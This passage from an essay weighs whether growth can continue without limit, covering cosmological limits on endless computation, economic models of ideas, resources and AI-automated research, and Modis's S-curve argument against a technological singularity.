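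If dark energy is changing as the surveys suggest, the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits may not apply. Lahav and Shah calculate that matter would dominate the universe again in about 6 billion years, and that the expansion rate would then fall towards zero. There would be no permanent horizon and no minimum temperature. With constant dark energy, the expansion rate would level off at about 84% of its present value.

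But this forecast comes from a formula that astronomers chose for describing the past. It is

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. With Lahav and Shah's values of −0.75 for w₀ and −0.85 for wₐ, w exceeds 1/3, the value for light, once the universe is 2.3 times its present size, and then rises forever. No one has a physical reason to expect that. The same formula implies that w was below −1 in the past, which the simplest theories of changing dark energy, including those that Freese and Kinney studied, don't allow. So even a firm discovery that dark energy has changed wouldn't tell us whether it will disappear.

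If dark energy disappeared, leaving a flat universe dominated by matter, the background radiation would cool quickly enough for Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman's 1999 objections would still apply, though. They expected any civilisation in such a universe to end up either isolated with a finite amount of energy or inside a black hole.

### Energy from uneven expansion or collapse

Krauss and Starkman's claim that no civilisation can collect infinite energy leaves out one possible source. If space expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, light travelling in different directions cools at different rates, and the resulting temperature differences can drive an engine. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), showed that this could power endless computing, however small the unevenness is. In their slowest case, the total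 information processed grows only as the logarithm of time.

Barrow and Hervik's result requires a universe that is "open", meaning that space curves like a saddle, and that has no lasting dark energy. Measurements suggest that space is close to flat, and in a flat universe the effect dies away too quickly. They agree that information processing must eventually stop in a universe with a positive cosmological constant.

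Frank Tipler, the physicist behind the Omega Point theory, relied on uneven collapse instead. If the universe stopped expanding and collapsed faster in some directions than in others, the temperature differences would grow without limit. Tipler argued that a civilisation could use them to compute ever faster and complete infinitely many calculations before the final moment. Among the schemes for endless computing, only this one has a finite-time singularity.

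Dyson had considered a collapsing universe in 1979 and reached the opposite conclusion. He assumed that a thinker would warm up with the background radiation, and found that it would need infinite energy for a finite number of thoughts. Tipler proposed that an uneven collapse would supply that energy. No one knows whether it could, because the known laws of physics break down before the density becomes infinite.

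The bigger problem is that the universe shows no sign of collapsing. It is still expanding, and both models that Lahav and Shah compare predict that it will expand forever. The recent survey data have revived the idea of a collapse, but *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls it only a "remote possibility". Tipler's argument also requires a particular kind of collapse and a civilisation that survives it.

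A civilisation that can't last forever in this universe might try to send its knowledge to another, as Kurzweil suggested. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, calculated the odds that a message would get through. With a positive cosmological constant, new universes should occasionally form inside the old one, and one of them might swallow a sealed container holding the message. But black holes should form more often by a factor of about e^(10¹²²), so a black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first.

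An attempt to create a new universe by crushing a small region until it collapses is more likely to succeed if that universe expands very fast. But fast expansion would tear apart any message container that wasn't tiny, which limits the length of the message. Even for a message as long as one ordinary book, the number of attempts needed would exceed the number of particles in the visible universe. Garriga and colleagues' remaining hope is that exotic forms of negative energy might make such attempts unnecessary.

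### Endless thinking and endless learning

Even if Dyson's scheme allows endless thinking, knowledge would grow much more slowly than the amount of thinking done. To keep learning without forgetting, a thinker needs a memory that keeps growing, and a digital memory can't have more parts than there are atoms available to build it. Freese and Kinney conclude that in an accelerating universe, a finite system might compute forever but could store only a finite number of memories, because the material for more would be out of reach.

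Dyson hoped to get around this with analogue memory. One of his examples is the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could set and later read more and more precisely as the stars moved apart. The memory's capacity would grow as the logarithm of time, or by about one bit each time the age of the universe doubles. Between now and the year 10¹⁰⁰, each angle would gain about 300 bits. Over the same period, Dyson's example allows the total number of thoughts to grow about 3 × 10²²-fold. The thoughts wouldn't have to repeat, but the thinker could record only a vanishing share of them. Dyson acknowledged that this severely limits how fast anyone could acquire permanent new knowledge.

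Slow growth of this kind still has no ceiling. In *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, Ord (2024) asks which rates of endless growth are physically possible. Even in an infinite universe, the speed of light prevents anything that depends on gathering matter or energy from growing faster than t³ in the long run. But some measurable quantities don't depend on gathering resources. For example, the interval between a lamp's flashes could grow much faster than t³ without the lamp using much energy.

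Ord derives a limit on these quantities from the theory of computing. Alan Turing proved that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. The Busy Beaver function, BB(n), is the longest running time of any program of size n that eventually stops. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the sixth is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

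If the intervals between the lamp's flashes grew faster than BB(n), you could use them to tell whether any given program would ever stop, which Turing proved no ordinary computer can do. You would run the program for as long as the matching interval, and if it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. Most physicists and computer scientists assume that no physical machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can't. If they are right, no measurable quantity can grow faster than BB(n).

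The same reasoning sets a minimum speed for growth without end. A quantity that grows forever can't grow more slowly than the inverse of the Busy Beaver function. That inverse is still only 4 after 47 million steps. The thoughts and memories in Dyson's scenario both grow much faster than this, so Ord's limits don't rule them out. But Ord notes that if the part of the universe we can affect has only finitely many possible states, no measurable quantity can grow forever at any speed.

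## Whether knowledge and economic value can outgrow physical resources

Physics limits energy, matter and the number of calculations, but people value these mostly for what they can do with them, which depends on what they know. So the usual reply to the physicists is that output could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy, because better ideas would let people get more value from each joule. This growth could continue indefinitely only if people kept finding new ideas and those ideas kept adding value.

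### Ideas can be reused

The economist Paul Romer built the modern theory of growth on the difference between ideas and objects. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), he called ideas "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves as much of it for everyone else. Oral rehydration therapy, for example, is a mixture of water, sugar and salt that keeps people with severe diarrhoea alive. A million nurses can follow the recipe at once, though each dose needs its own ingredients.

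Suppose a firm builds a second factory identical to its first, with the same number of workers and machines. Output doubles, although the firm has no new designs, because both factories use the old ones. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. Income per person can therefore rise with the total stock of ideas, even if the number of ideas per person falls. (Kremer's explanation of accelerating population growth rests on the same fact.)

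But the recipe can't rehydrate anyone by itself, because people need some matter and energy to store, learn and apply an idea. A new idea can raise the value of everything people already have since it can be reused, but another rise requires another idea.

### How combinations multiply

New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as ideas accumulate. A set of 100 ideas has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

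The economist Martin Weitzman turned this into a theory of growth in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), where researchers cross existing ideas in pairs, as plant breeders cross varieties. Suppose they start with 100 ideas and 1% of pairs produce a useful new one. The 4,950 possible pairs give about 50 new ideas. Pairing those 50 with each other and with the original 100 gives about 62 more. As this continues, the stock of ideas grows from 100 to 150, 212, 324, 624 and then 2,044, and its percentage growth rate soon rises steeply.

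But researchers have to test all those pairs. In the example, there are 4,950 in the first round, 142,000 in the fifth and 1.9 million in the sixth. If researchers can manage only 10,000 tests a round, they find at most 100 new ideas a round and the acceleration stops. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to develop potential ideas into usable ones, since we will never run short of potential ideas. In his model, long-run growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how much people save and how much they spend on developing ideas.

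Most combinations are also useless. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, showed in 2023 that if the quality of combinations follows an exponential distribution, so that very good ones are very rare, the quality of the best of M combinations is roughly proportional to log M. One extra component doubles the number of combinations but raises the quality of the best one by only a fixed amount. Explosive growth in the number of combinations is therefore compatible with ordinary progress.

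AI could loosen Weitzman's constraint by testing far more ideas. But testing takes computers and laboratories, which brings the physical limits back in.

### Cakes, ovens and flour

Economists were already debating this in the 1970s. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that production always turns concentrated energy and materials into dispersed waste, so even an economy that isn't growing runs down a finite stock. His former student Herman Daly wanted society to hold its use of energy and materials at a level the planet could sustain. Daly thought technology and quality of life could still improve in such a "steady-state economy".

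Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, both of whom later won the Nobel prize, took the opposite side. In a simple version of the models they published in 1974, output is

Y = K^a × R^b

where K is capital (machines and buildings), R is the amount of natural resources that people use each year, and a and b are constants. If R halves, society can keep output constant by raising K by a factor of 2^(b/a). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that is 26% more capital. People can go on halving their resource use and adding capital, so that the total they ever use is finite while output never falls. Solow showed that this works if a is greater than b. Stiglitz added improving technology and found that output per person could even keep growing.

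Taken literally, the equation allows any amount of output from a tiny amount of resources, provided there is enough capital. Georgescu-Roegen called this a conjuring trick, and Daly compared it to baking a bigger cake from the same ingredients by using more cooks and a bigger oven.

Whether the trick works depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Solow's equation has σ = 1, so output needs some resources, but any amount will do. Now take σ = 1/2. In its simplest form the equation becomes

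1/Y = 1/K + 1/R

and Y can never exceed R, however much capital people build. A ceiling on resources is then a ceiling on output, unless technology keeps raising what each unit of resources can do.

Stiglitz replied in 1997 that he and Solow had meant their models to cover the next 50 or 60 years. That is a fair defence, but it means the models don't support any claim about endless growth. We can infer little about an economy that uses almost no resources from an equation that fits the range of capital and resources we have seen.

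### How much value an atom can hold

If growth continued long enough, each atom would have to provide an implausibly large amount of economic value. In *Limits to growth* (2009), quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, the economist Robin Hanson considered an economy that doubles every fifteen years. After ten thousand years, its output would have multiplied by 10²⁰⁰. There are about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

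Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes the same point with slower growth. If output grew 2% a year, it would double every 35 years and reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's level after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to sustain several economies the size of today's world economy.

One objection to a physical limit on value is that people pay for arrangements of atoms, and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. A tiny memory could record that one thing is worth 10⁷¹ times as much as another, because the number 10⁷¹ fits into 236 bits. Nobody has derived a maximum for output per atom, so anyone who calls a figure impossible because it sounds too large is assuming what they set out to prove.

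In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers by asking what such values would mean to the people who hold them. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy there is a person who lives a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach this total in about 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better.

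Karnofsky grants that this isn't a proof and that such growth is possible in theory. I would make a narrower claim than the slogan about atoms does. The steady 2% trend is only a couple of centuries old, and nobody has offered a reason to expect it to last for another 8,000 years. Karnofsky also thinks it more natural that people who understood value well enough to create such experiences would quickly arrange matter in the best possible way, after which growth would stop.

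Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that unless present physics is badly wrong, both economic growth and value in a much broader sense have finite limits, though the second limit is far higher. Their argument doesn't rely on intuition. Part of it is that assigning values takes information, and a finite mind can distinguish only finitely many levels of value. A mind with 10²² bits, or roughly a gram of matter at one bit per atom, could distinguish 2 to the power of 10²² levels. If each level were worth one unit more than the last, 2% annual growth would take more than 10²³ years to reach the highest, so this limit is too distant to affect any forecast.

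### How far value has separated from energy and materials

So far, output and physical inputs have both grown, but output has grown faster. Economists call this relative decoupling. In absolute decoupling, output rises while resource use stays flat or falls. The world as a whole would need absolute decoupling to grow on a fixed supply of energy.

Some countries' economies have grown without using more energy. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its output was about 60% larger. This is partly because Americans now import many goods that take a lot of energy to make, and that energy is counted in other countries' figures.

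Imports can make a single country's resource use look lower, but not the world's. World energy use rose by about 1.3% in 2025, and economic output rose roughly twice as fast. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2024 that people were extracting more than 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, compared with 30 billion in 1970. World output grew about fivefold over that time, so the world now produces more value per tonne, but the tonnage still more than tripled.

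In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrialised countries, though, had recently cut carbon emissions while their economies grew. Carbon is the easiest case, because a solar panel can replace a coal plant without anyone using less electricity. They also found no relative decoupling from useful exergy, the part of the energy that does the intended work after losses in engines, boilers and power lines. This suggests that much of the progress came from cutting losses, which can't continue once few losses are left.

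If output grew a thousandfold on a flat supply of energy, energy would not stay as cheap as it is now relative to other things. At that price, the whole supply would cost a tiny fraction of world income and a single rich person could buy it all, so buyers would bid up the price. The effect on growth again depends on σ. If people could replace energy with other things easily enough, its share of spending would still fall, and growth could continue. If they couldn't, energy would take a growing share of income and output would approach a ceiling.

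This evidence shows that the world hasn't yet grown on a fixed energy supply, but it doesn't rule out such growth. Energy use has risen for two centuries, so the record is a poor test of what people would do if the supply were fixed.

### Why research gets harder

Even if better ideas can always add value, they may become too hard to find. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for this, which Ord writes as

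dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their general productivity. The power λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 1/2. The power β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

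Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They found that it was falling almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any increase in the growth rate. Research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep incomes growing at the same pace.

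Chip research has become only slightly harder per unit of progress. Its productivity fell by 6.8% a year, compared with 5.1% for the whole economy, but chips were also improving at about 35% a year, far faster than technology in general. If λ = 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3.1 for the whole economy. Doubling the level of technology therefore raises the number of researchers needed for a given growth rate by 15% for chips and almost ninefold for the whole economy.

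Jones's equation sets no ceiling on A, the level of technology. But if β is 3.1, technology improves by 1.5% a year at first, and the number of researchers never changes, the first doubling of A takes about 160 years and the second about 1,400. After a few centuries, few people would notice the growth.

### What changes when AI does the research

The number of researchers has had to rise to keep progress going, and people can't multiply very fast. AI systems can. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on it. With a fixed amount of computing power C, twice the efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

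dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

The power of A has risen by λ. If λ is greater than β, the power is above 1 and the equation has a finite-time singularity, even though each new idea is harder to find than the last.

When a technology improves at a steady rate, β/λ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. So λ is greater than β if the technology has been improving faster than its research effort was growing. By this estimate, λ is about five times β for chips, but only about a third of β for the economy as a whole. It doesn't matter here how much of the research was duplicated, because only the ratio counts. The estimate can't show whether that ratio will stay the same as the technology approaches its limits.

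Ord says this kind of model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the AI systems become cheaper and more numerous but not cleverer. He considers it a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

The equation also leaves out some obstacles. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the term L^λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a quadrillion. But some research steps have to wait for the results of others. If no number of researchers could speed up work more than a hundredfold, L^λ would stop growing at that point, and the singularity would disappear for any β above zero. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though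 probably a later one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers may have to wait to use them. How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on four AI companies, but present data don't settle the question. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power replaced each other easily, while in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they hardly did.

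### Feedback through the whole economy

Better AI can also lead to more spending on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output finances more computing power to run experiments, train models and operate them. Growth also produces more data. The loop can operate in the whole economy or inside one company, where output means revenue.

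*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

AI research in two fields can together produce a singularity even when neither field would alone. Suppose λ/β is 0.8 for AI software. Even if AI does all the software research, there is no singularity, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. Now suppose AI also does some chip research, with a weight of 5% against 95% for humans, and λ/β is 5 for chips. Because better chips also mean more AI researchers, this adds 5% of 5, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05, just over the threshold.

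Davidson and colleagues got a similar result from a simulation. They set its parameters to match recent trends in AI progress, then assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reached infinity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and its result is likely to be sensitive to its inputs because it is so close to a threshold. In my example, lowering the software ratio from 0.8 to 0.7 removes the singularity.

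In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the extreme case in which machines do all the work. Output is then Y = AK, where A is technology and K is the stock of machines. When people invest a fixed share of output in new machines, K grows at a rate proportional to A. If technology improves exponentially, the economy's growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.

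If machines do all the research as well, the explosion gets worse. Take λ = 1, so that dA/dt is proportional to K × A^(1−β). Solving the two equations together shows that K ends up proportional to A^(1+β). Substituting this gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+β) × A^(1−β) = A².

The β cancels out, so the equation has a singularity no matter how hard ideas are to find. The growing number of machines makes up for the difficulty. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically on its own. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself.

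The derivation assumes that the number of machines, K, can grow without limit, which is physically impossible. Once K stops growing, the A² term disappears and Jones's equation applies again with a fixed number of researchers. Technology would still improve, but more and more slowly.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that if every task is essential and machines can't do all of them, the tasks that improve slowest end up limiting growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter.

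They use σ to describe how easily one task can replace another. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes to some group of tasks, and suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

if σ is below 1. The table applies this to software, which accounts for about 2% of the US economy, to cognitive work that accounts for a third, and to 95% of all tasks.

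| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 or more | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 in their main calculations. At that value, infinitely good software would add less than 1% to output, and infinitely productive AI on 95% of tasks would less than quadruple it. The calculation leaves out the gain from moving displaced workers into the remaining tasks, so the true effect of automating cognitive work should be larger. But moving workers can't make output infinite, because the number of workers is also finite.

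Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI gradually takes over both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than on the old trend. In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, at 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

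Output never becomes infinite if people must always do some essential tasks. When Jones and Tonetti set the share of such tasks at 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Yet in the slower version, this future looks the same for the next 75 years as the one that ends in a singularity, so nobody could tell from output during those years whether machines would ever do the last 3% of tasks.

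These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, and they describe the measurement as "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a draft, and its results have changed. Balsinde (2026) reports an advantage of 5 points in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

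Their slower version also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year forever. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, long-run growth in that version is 19 times population growth, or 19% a year. If the population instead peaks this century, as the UN expects, the same formula gives long-run growth of zero.

### What the two sides assume

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Their models are closer than the headlines suggest. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do every task, at least if machines improve fast enough. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. So the disagreement is largely about how soon machines will be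 able to do the last remaining tasks, which growth models can't predict.

Much depends on σ, and the historical evidence favours a low value. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour. But such estimates describe tasks as people organise them now, and people redesign work over time. Shops, for example, replaced lift operators with push-button lifts rather than with robots that could work the old ones. If AI systems reorganised production from scratch, tasks that look essential today might turn out not to be, and σ could be higher over several decades than over one. I know of no good measurement of this long-run value. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly while humans still decide which matrix to invert, but that decision is also a task that AI may learn to do.

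The two sides also assume different returns to research. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on the whole economy, where ideas have become much harder to find, while Davidson and colleagues rely on trends in AI, where progress has been fast. It is reasonable to expect returns to AI research to be closer to those in chip research than to the average across farming, medicine and retail, but less reasonable to expect this of every field that AI would have to transform before the whole economy could grow explosively.

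The efficiency of AI software and economic output measure different kinds of growth. Over the same period, efficiency could rise through every level that physics allows while output rose by 1%, and both measurements would be correct. Output is the better measure of how much richer people are, but it would be a bad guide to how capable or dangerous AI had become.

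## The argument that every exponential is the start of an S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, argues that all natural growth follows an S-curve. He holds that today's fastest trends are already close to the bend, so they can grow only about another tenfold. Most arguments for a ceiling name something that will run out, such as energy or new ideas, but Modis argues from the shape of growth. His case for a near ceiling is unusually specific and includes dates.

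### Rabbits, AIDS and oil

Modis starts from logistic growth, such as that of rabbits in a fenced field where grass eventually runs short. A rumour spreads the same way, because someone who has heard it has to meet someone who hasn't. Modis extends this pattern to sales of new products, economic output and the spread of technologies.

Forecasting with S-curves has had successes. Using data up to 1988, Modis fitted an S-curve to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS. His curve levelled off at 2.3%, while other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The share stopped rising at about 2.3% in the mid-1990s, then fell as treatment improved.

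His example of US oil has held up less well. The total amount of oil pumped since 1859 fitted an S-curve closely, which implied that yearly production would dwindle. But the curve described the oil that older methods could reach. Companies learned to extract oil from shale, and US production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, well above the previous peak in 1970.

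The estimated ceiling on world population depends heavily on which data the curve is fitted to. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) fitted a curve to the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In the 2012 chapter he also fitted the population since the time of Christ, and that curve levels off around the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%, which is nearly 200 times the first ceiling. Modis suggests that the population might grow from the lower ceiling to the higher one through further S-curves, in which case the lower ceiling would mark only the end of one phase of growth.

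### How far an S-curve falls behind

Kurzweil wrote that exponential trends have a "knee", a stage where they start to look explosive. Modis correctly objects that an exponential has no such point, since the apparent bend moves whenever you change the vertical scale of the graph. He therefore looks for the knee on an S-curve, where the curve starts to diverge from the exponential it first resembled.

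Let M be the ceiling, a the initial growth rate and t₀ the date when growth is halfway to the ceiling. The logistic curve is

X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Long before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential

E = Me^(a(t − t₀)).

Dividing one by the other gives

X/E = 1/(1 + e^(a(t − t₀))) = 1 − X/M.

So a logistic curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling lies a fraction f below the matching exponential. If it is 13% below, it has reached 13% of its ceiling and has room to grow another 7.7-fold. (Modis divides the gap by the lower curve instead of the higher one, so he calls this a 15% deviation.)

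Modis thinks people would notice a gap of that size, so a trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13% of its ceiling. This sets a minimum for the growth still to come. He bases the maximum on an analogy with trees. Just as a seedling less than a tenth of its final height may be eaten by a rabbit, he argues, a process below 10% of its ceiling can't seriously affect society. From these two limits, Modis concludes in *There Will Be No Singularity* that any trend now near its knee can grow only another seven- to tenfold.

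The whole case for a nearby ceiling thus depends on the seedling analogy, which is weak. Modis himself counts the Internet as one of the great turning points in history and dates it to 1995, when fewer than one person in a hundred was online. The Internet has since reached most of humanity, so it had a serious effect when it was far below 10% of its ceiling.

His estimates of the knee's level and date have also changed. In 2006 he put the knee between 3% and 28% of the ceiling, and allowed for as much as a hundredfold further growth. In 2012 he put it between 7% and 13%. In the 2006 critique he let the power of supercomputers grow exponentially until 2045, to 6 × 10²³ operations a second, and placed the knee there, which allowed about nine orders of magnitude of growth before it. In the 2012 chapter he treated the present as the knee, which removes that growth.

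The formula gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If measurements accurate to 5% show no shortfall from exponential growth, the ceiling is at least 20 times today's level, but it could be a trillion times higher. A commenter in *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong discussion, complains that people tend to draw the S-curve with us halfway up when we may be only 1% of the way. At 1%, the shortfall is also 1%, which few social or economic statistics are precise enough to show.

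In practice the bend is even harder to see, because forecasters don't know the matching exponential and have to fit one to the same data. Modis found that until 1951, an exponential described US oil production about as well as an S-curve did. By then, production had reached 20% of the supposed ceiling.

### Slowdowns that didn't last

Modis also claimed in 2012 that several important trends were already slowing. One was US economic output, which he thought had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve, so that growth would progressively slow from 2013. By his measure, a logistic curve fitted the data three times better than an exponential. But an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so a logistic can always fit at least as well, and it will fit better whenever growth has slowed a little, whatever the reason.

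After the midpoint of a logistic curve, each year's gain is smaller than the last. But the US economy grew by about a third between 2012 and 2024, or 2.4% a year after inflation, compared with 1.8% a year over the previous twelve years. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, which makes the later one look stronger by comparison. Growth is also slower than it was in the 1950s and 1960s, so Modis was right that a single exponential doesn't describe the whole record, but the progressive slowdown he expected hasn't happened.

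His forecasts for the Internet were further off. He thought the share of people online had reached its ceiling at 72% in the United States, would rise little above 67% in the European Union, and would stop at 33% elsewhere after ten years. He expected billions more people to come online eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users rose from about one billion in 2005 to two billion in 2010 and three billion in 2015. By 2024, more than 90% of Americans and Europeans and about two-thirds of the world's population were online.

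The result for chips is more mixed. Modis expected about three more generations, which would multiply the number of transistors on a microprocessor by less than eight. Nvidia's largest chip had 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, more than eleven times as many. But the count took almost three years on average to double, not the two years of Moore's law, so growth did slow somewhat.

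Modis also applied the S-curve to the Windows operating system, which was a stranger choice. He argued that new versions of a technology come out more and more slowly until the midpoint of its life, then more and more quickly. Windows XP had gone the longest before a successor appeared, so he took it as the midpoint and estimated that the technology would be 69–80% exhausted by 2012. Windows 10 later went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

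Modis also expected a slowdown because he thought society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. Deaths in US road accidents stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades, despite huge changes in cars and traffic. He attributed the fall after 1980 to travellers switching to aeroplanes. But Americans now drive about twice as far in total as they did in 1980, and the death rate is about half what it was. Societies do respond to danger, and may respond to AI, but we can't infer from this the level at which they will stop a trend.

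Other forecasters have made the same mistake of expecting growth to slow too soon. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points to official forecasts that repeatedly predicted new solar installations would level off while they kept growing. His other examples are UN forecasts of falling birth rates and an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI's progress in early 2026. He also gives an example of a real ceiling, the aircraft speed record, which rose through several generations of engines to about 3,500 km/h and has stayed there. An engineer who knew the engines' limits and an economist who knew that no government would pay for better ones could have predicted that ceiling, but the shape of the early curve would not have revealed it.

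Alexander suggests guessing that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, that means another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The rule is better than assuming that the curve is bending now, but its result depends on the start date chosen. Kurzweil traces his trend in computing power per dollar back to 1890, so the rule gives that trend more than another century.

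### When one S-curve follows another

In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil says that he had already made the point about S-curves, and that new technologies take over from those that reach their limits. He considers national output, AIDS and road deaths irrelevant because his claim concerns only information technology. He would also count the bits transmitted over the Internet rather than its users, since the number of users can't exceed the number of people.

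A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose a new technique arrives every twenty years and has ten times the capacity of the one before. The first levels off at 10, the second at 100, and the third at 1,000. The total then grows about tenfold every twenty years, with some bumps, for as long as the series lasts. But if the first technique adds 100, the second 50, the third 25, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 200, however many techniques arrive.

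Modis expects the second outcome. He says that small S-curves make up a larger one, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. The history of physics may be another example. LePoire reports in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that the S-curve he fitted to it is made up of smaller ones, one for each branch of physics.

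These cases show that a series of S-curves can level off, but two of them had to, because there are only so many stable elements to discover and only so much of Italy to cover with track. Kurzweil agrees that computing has limits too, but he thinks it can still improve trillions of times over, as it had already done since the first computers. He and Modis therefore disagree about whether the larger S-curve levels off soon or much later, and drawing such a curve doesn't settle it. The height of the curve depends on the resources and techniques available. LePoire considers how history might have gone without coal or oil, in which case growth could have slowed at an earlier stage.

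Modis also expects a lull between one S-curve and the next, often as long as the period of fast growth. A lull happens only if the next technique isn't ready when the old one nears its limit. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, while they were still making vacuum tubes smaller, so the two technologies overlapped. Software can also improve while hardware continues on its own curve. Kurzweil cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

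In a short comment on the same chapter, Vinge asks what level of computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach it. A sevenfold improvement might be enough or far too little. Modis's figure can't rule out a singularity unless we know how close today's technology is to that level.

### Twenty-eight milestones

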